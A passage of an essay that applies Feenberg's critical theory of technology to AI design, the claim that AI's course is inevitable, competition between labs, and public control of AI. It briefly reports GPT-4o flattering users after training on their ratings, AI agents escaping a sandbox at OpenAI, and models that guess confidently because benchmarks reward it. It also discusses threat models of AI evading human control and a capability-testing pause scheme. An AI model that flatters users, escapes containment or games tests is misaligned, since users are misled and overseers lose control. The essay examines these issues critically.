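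It is harder to establish whose interests the code served. A company that sells subscriptions benefits when people use its product heavily, and OpenAI did measure use, but its accounts give no sign that revenue influenced the weights. In Feenberg's thought experiment, cooperatives would have no use for the assembly line. Users who ran their own chatbot company, however, would probably still ask each other which answers they liked, and they might end up with the same flattery. So although the case is good evidence that a value judgment entered the design, it is only weak evidence that the judgment favoured the powerful.

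Feenberg's account of what follows a public complaint fits better. McCarthy and Feenberg discuss how car makers rejected the demand for cleaner city air until legislation forced them to meet it. The demand is now part of automotive engineering textbooks, and the public no longer has to press it. OpenAI likewise promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to let behaviour problems stop a launch. Engineers may come to see those tests as an ordinary part of finishing a model. But no law made OpenAI adopt them, and it is free to drop them.

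### Guessing or admitting ignorance

Developers can train a chatbot either to guess when it lacks a fact or to reply "I don't know", so someone has to decide how much confidence is enough for it to answer.

Users want different things from AI, as they did from the two rival bicycles. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may welcome a guess, but a pharmacist checking a dose will not. No single rate of guessing is best for everyone, so engineering alone cannot pick one.

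If two developers' models guess at different rates, however, that alone doesn't show that social interests shaped those rates. Developers use different data and methods, and some may have given the matter little thought. To find a technical code, a researcher would need to learn why a developer accepted a particular rate. One place to look is the tests on which developers compete. If a test gives no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only raise the score. A developer who trained a model for that test could produce one that guesses confidently, even if nobody had decided that confidence matters more than admitting uncertainty.

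### What remains of neutrality

Defenders of neutrality can point out that the same chatbot will draft a eulogy and debug a payroll program. Users can also instruct it to respond differently, and in 2025 OpenAI planned to let them choose among several default personalities. This flexibility sets AI apart from a dam or an assembly line. But someone still has to choose the defaults, and many users will never change them. A person who asked GPT-4o for a frank opinion of a bad plan in April 2025, before OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update, could easily have received praise instead.

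The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends neutrality on different grounds, arguing that values lie in people and not in artefacts. Feenberg can accept much of this, since he never thought that taking a machine apart would reveal its purpose. His argument requires only that a design favours some outcomes because of what its makers wanted or overlooked. Even if the values lie in OpenAI's staff, the staff still affected users through the design, so the effects don't depend only on how people use the tool. When the flattery appeared, OpenAI changed the model rather than asking 500 million people to be less susceptible to it.

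Some of Feenberg's followers make a stronger claim than they need. In an interview in *Critique, technology, and innovation* (Penttilä and Cressman, 2025), Darryl Cressman, a former student of Feenberg's, says that "nothing is ever neutral", and gives the example that designers favour right-handed people. This is a real bias, but "neutral" has four senses, and AI is less neutral in some of them than in others.

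Of the claims made for technology's neutrality, the claim that it embodies universal truth is the most defensible. Reinforcement learning uses the same mathematics in Beijing and San Francisco. But because it works with whatever reward the developer supplies, the developer cannot use the mathematics to decide which reward to choose.

The claim that technology is indifferent to politics is partly true of AI. A model will run wherever there is suitable hardware, but OpenAI admits that a single default cannot capture every preference across every culture. The claim that technology is indifferent to ends is also partly true, because a general model has many uses. But unlike a hammer, a model is trained to refuse some requests, and its developers decide which ones.

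The claim that there is a single standard of efficiency is the weakest. It is nearly true of mathematical problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. But when a person in distress asks for advice, an answer can be accurate, kind, safe or welcome, and these qualities can conflict. OpenAI has to decide how much each quality counts before it can say which model gives advice more efficiently, so it cannot base that decision on efficiency.

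### Democratic AI and the problem of numbers

Other people might make such decisions differently. Levi Checketts of Hong Kong Baptist University considers this possibility in "Whose Ghost in the Machine?", the keynote lecture listed in Gonzaga University's *About the Conference* (2025). Checketts uses Feenberg's concepts to argue that most AI projects, even in China's partly controlled economy, have a capitalist technical code because their developers pursue profit and growth. A democratic AI would need a different technical code. Ordinary people could tag data, write software or give feedback, and small coalitions could build systems for social needs.

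Checketts doubts that participation would be enough, since a system trained on masses of data can reinforce the prejudices of the society that produced the data. The GPT-4o case supports this doubt, because feedback collected from a huge number of users through ChatGPT's rating buttons helped make the model flatter people. OpenAI said afterwards that it was exploring "democratic feedback" on its defaults. But by Feenberg's standard, people who rate answers gain little power unless they also help decide what the ratings are for.

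Checketts therefore suggests a more radical rule from Catholic liberation theology, the "option for the poor", which would put the interests of the worst off first. The lecture concedes that boards of directors are unlikely to approve AI designed to redistribute wealth and power. It also raises the more basic difficulty that AI has to turn every value into a quantity before it can calculate, which makes it easy to value everything only for its use. If so, a new technical code might not be enough to make AI serve other values.

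Feenberg had already responded to an earlier version of this argument. Heidegger said in 1962 that the computer's yes-or-no signals would determine what language could be, and the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard predicted in 1979 that people would abandon any knowledge they could not translate into machine language. Feenberg calls such reflections "embarrassingly wide of the mark", because people went on to fill the Internet with all kinds of expressive talk. This reply is weaker against Checketts, because the Internet carries words people have written, whereas an AI model calculates its own answers, and its training rewards whatever the developer has managed to score.

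Even so, the GPT-4o case suggests that using numbers does less harm than deciding by numbers alone. OpenAI could have acted on the testers' unease even though it was not a quantity. The company has since committed to stopping a launch on qualitative grounds even when the trial figures look good. If it keeps that commitment, its models will still run on numbers, but people will be able to reject a model for reasons nobody has scored.

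## Is the course of AI inevitable?

OpenAI can reject a model its testers dislike, but a company that keeps doing so may fall behind competitors that don't. Many people in the industry conclude that nobody can choose what happens with AI. When they call its course inevitable, they may mean that somebody will build powerful AI, that it will take its present form, or that society will have to adapt to it. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

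Feenberg's argument challenges the claim that AI must take its present form. If several designs would work, the fact that AI is coming doesn't settle which one people will build. His argument does little to challenge the claim that somebody will build powerful AI, since he accepts that technology advances. It also gives people a reason to be suspicious when they are told that society must adapt, since English factory owners said the same about child labour and were wrong.

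### The argument from the "tech tree"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the strongest version of inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They stand to gain if engineers believe them, so their evidence needs checking.

Barnett and colleagues picture technology as a tree that people discover rather than design, in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. As evidence, they point out that inventors who have never heard of each other often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost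 identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

The aluminium case is awkward for Feenberg because Hall and Héroult arrived at the same process, and there may sometimes be only one good method. But inventors who don't know each other can still live in similar societies and learn the same chemistry, so the coincidence doesn't show what a differently organized society would have invented. The comparison between Spain and the Aztecs is better evidence, since their civilizations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years and both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. However, it covers only broad categories of invention, while Feenberg's bicycle history concerns which kind of bicycle people would ride, a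 dispute that wouldn't appear in a list that recorded only "bicycles".

With AI, the dispute is over whether to build tools that help workers or agents that replace them. Barnett and colleagues expect agents to become dominant. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This argument is convincing for work in which people care only about the result, but less so for teaching or government, where people may also care who does the work and who is accountable for it.

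The hardest cases for this argument are technologies that societies gave up. Barnett and colleagues reply that the United States could nearly end nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and spread despite efforts to stop them. They think human cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. These are reasonable answers, although most countries have never built nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, even if they cannot forgo it. Feenberg needs little more than that, because the boiler law regulated steamboats without abolishing them.

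The same concession weakens the claim that society must adapt. Even if machines end up doing every job, the tech tree does not determine who will own them or how people without wages will live. Inevitability is also not a reason to hurry. In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 observes that hardly anyone thinks death should come as fast as possible just because it is certain. Barnett and colleagues offer separate reasons for haste, such as new medical cures.

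### Competition as the cause

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Luke Drago, himself a start-up founder, thinks people can already favour some technologies over others, as he writes in *Technocalvinism*. Both may be right, but they still need to account for a mechanism that the political scientist Allan Dafoe described in 2015.

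Even if every society chooses its technology freely, some choices will make a society richer or better armed, and its neighbours then have to copy it or risk losing their markets or their independence. Eventually, most surviving societies use the more powerful technology, though nobody may have wanted that outcome. Dafoe calls this "military–economic adaptationism". He thinks the scale of a study affects what historians find, so they may see plenty of choice when they study one machine but very little when they study whole civilizations.

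Feenberg takes a similar view of markets, where capitalists who do not conform "disappear from the scene". He concludes that people need different economic structures. But Dafoe's mechanism would still operate between countries, whatever structures each had at home.

Market and military competition also differ in who sets the conditions for survival. A legislature can change the conditions in a market, as Congress did for steamboats, but it can't do the same for war, because the enemy helps to decide which weapons a country needs. Feenberg's remedy therefore works for firms under one government, but it doesn't obviously work between governments.

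Feenberg explains where Soviet planners got their factory designs but not why they kept them. Dafoe's mechanism also fills this gap, since a government that expected conflict with richer countries had good reason to copy whatever made them strong. When McCarthy asked in the 2023 interview why Feenberg's work had paid relatively little attention to competition between states, Feenberg talked instead about his search for a different kind of modernity. Later in the interview he agreed that states would go on competing, and recalled that the Japanese had Westerners teach them to make a bicycle, then a piano, a tank and an aeroplane. That sequence fits Dafoe's theory at least as well as Feenberg's.

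### The dispute over slowing AI

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI progress. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that they wanted these methods for future use and were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

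Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had already argued that a pause by one company would only change who was ahead.

On 12 September Amodei proposed that the industry slow down together. OpenAI's head Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's head Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, for the Associated Press, that they accuse the rivals of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to progress more slowly than they would have under competition,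 which they say makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

An American developer therefore falls behind its competitors if it slows down alone, and risks a lawsuit if it agrees with them to slow down together. Lawfare explains that this kind of antitrust case depends on an agreement, so a company that pauses on its own raises little concern. Ten months earlier, Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

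Both obstacles come from human decisions, not from computers. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies discuss safety, though Altman saw no need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and President Trump rejected calls for regulation. Hawley and Trump could have decided differently, and voters can ask them to defend their decisions, even if a determinist could treat the refusals as more evidence that nobody will stop AI. So within the United States, the course of AI depends partly on laws and markets that people maintain.

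An American waiver would not bind other countries. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the coming upheaval "both turbulent and inevitable". He thought even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped. Dafoe's theory explains this worry better than Feenberg's does. Yet eight months later Amodei was proposing a slowdown. His proposal shows that a confident claim about what nobody can do may not hold for a year, though it doesn't show that a slowdown would work. His rivals also gave up little by supporting it publicly.

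The lawsuit also complicates Feenberg's account of public action. He counts lawsuits among the main ways people influence technology, but these subscribers used one to oppose a slowdown. Still, he might share their complaint that a few companies were settling a public question among themselves. He could oppose a private agreement and still favour a slowdown that people outside the companies had helped to decide on.

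### Other kinds of AI

Competition might force somebody to build powerful AI without determining what form it takes. In *The AI We Deserve*, an essay in Boston Review (2024), the technology critic Evgeny Morozov asks what computer scientists might have built without the Cold War. Early AI researchers relied on funding from the military and on companies such as IBM. Morozov argues that these patrons wanted machines that would pursue a fixed goal efficiently, as a clerk does. The General Problem Solver, a 1957 program supported by the RAND Corporation, worked best on problems with exactly defined goals.

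Morozov takes his alternative from Hans Otto Storm, an engineer and novelist who imagined a Stone Age man who notices a stone that would make a spearhead while out walking, and only then thinks of making a spear. Morozov would like computers to help people discover aims this way, as well as achieve the ones they have. He finds precedents in South America in the early 1970s. Under Project Cybersyn, Salvador Allende's government in Chile planned to give workers who ran factories the statistics and displays to compare alternatives. Fernando Flores, whose later work with Terry Winograd appealed to Feenberg, commissioned the project. In Argentina, Oscar Varsavsky wanted computers to work out the costs of different styles of national development so that citizens could choose among them.

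Morozov's best evidence is a remark by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". He said that AI would have developed much more slowly in the United States if its founders had needed to persuade scientists in other fields to fund it. So AI's funders affected how fast it developed, but slower research might have led to the same machines. The South American projects used computers for planning and did not produce a rival method of AI. Chile's ended amid a political crisis and a coup, so its failure is not evidence of a bad design, though there is little evidence that the design was good. Morozov also reports that programs based on explicit rules lost out to neural networks, and the obvious explanation is that neural networks worked better.

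Morozov's own experience suggests a smaller, more plausible change. He cannot program, but he used ChatGPT to build a language-learning app in less than an afternoon. The app produced sixty personalized stories, with recordings, in fifteen minutes. But OpenAI charges it for every query, even one asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, and has no commercial reason to help users share answers that someone has already paid for. A public service could run a similar model and store common answers for everyone. The Internet offers a precedent. Feenberg points out that it had a decentralized structure before Google, Amazon and Facebook came to dominate it. There is therefore better reason to expect different AI services, under different owners, than a different basic method.

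### From a complaint to a specification

In Feenberg's account, people begin to change a design when someone notices harm. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water. A scientist helping them tested it and found lead. In the test, lead was an element with a certain atomic weight, while to the residents it was a danger to their children's growing brains and a sign of racial discrimination. Because the residents and scientists could both use the word "lead", the residents could take their complaint to people with the expertise to act on it.

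Feenberg calls the next step translation. Words such as "health" and "security" make sense to both the public and engineers, so engineers can turn a demand for clean water into a specification for a changed system. They may first need pressure from a protest or a lawsuit. Feenberg admits that the public is sometimes wrong, as in the movement against vaccines, but thinks successful interventions attract less notice because they become part of ordinary practice.

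ChatGPT's flattery followed much the same path, from users' complaints to new tests at OpenAI. Users could recognize that problem because it appeared in their own conversations, but they cannot see what a model does inside a company before release. In September 2026, Fortune reported, OpenAI said its AI agents had again escaped a "sandbox", a closed environment meant to contain them, and that it was pausing training for a second time. In a case like this, the public depends on the company to disclose the problem before anyone outside can name it.

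### Harm that nobody can undo

Feenberg says that the public intervenes "almost always a posteriori", after a technology is in use. He told McCarthy that people don't care enough to have an opinion until then. He is also "not convinced" that democratic interventions should become formal institutions. He thinks such institutions suit law better than technical work, because technical work is specialized and complex and takes a long time. He puts more trust in protests, lawsuits and boycotts than in citizens' juries.

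This approach assumes that people will have time to learn from their mistakes. Steamboats exploded for decades before Congress passed an effective law, and the country survived. But Huamani traces the recent debate about pacing AI to growing concern that it could evade human control. If an AI escaped control permanently, people could not get a better design by complaining afterwards. Feenberg's example has the same problem on a smaller scale, since clean water does not undo the harm to a child who has already drunk lead.

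Feenberg could reply that a rule people write after one accident is in place before the next. He notes that food safety problems were common in the United States in 1900 and that regulations have since required companies to meet standards. A minor AI failure could likewise lead to rules that prevent a major one. OpenAI's pause gives this some support, because the company responded to a failure that was not catastrophic. But OpenAI chose its own response, and rules based on small failures may not cover a more capable model that fails in a new way.

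Feenberg also observes that climate protesters interpret the weather with the help of scientific studies. They act partly on forecasts, which shows that people can organize against harm before it happens. But climate scientists have long records of rising temperatures, and nobody has a comparable record of AI systems permanently escaping human control.

His most far-reaching reply concerns investment. McCarthy and Feenberg discuss how businesses discount the future when they invest, counting a distant harm for much less than a present gain. Feenberg says the most important investment decisions can't go on being made this way. If the public had a say in them, it could act before a company built anything. But the public would need an institution to have a regular say, and he does not describe one. He also concedes that a socialist future is "not a live option today".

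Feenberg could accept such an institution without giving up much of his theory. He already accepts formal institutions for justice and government because without them "terrible things happen", and permanently losing control of AI would surely be terrible. Specialization is a good reason not to let a jury design a model, but a weaker reason to let the developer alone decide whether to continue training it.

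Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would allow action before anyone is injured. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger and met set safety thresholds. Experts could run the tests, but like boiler engineers, they could not calculate how much danger is acceptable. Most of the people who would bear that danger do not work for an AI company, and the scheme would meet Feenberg's standard only if those people helped set the thresholds.
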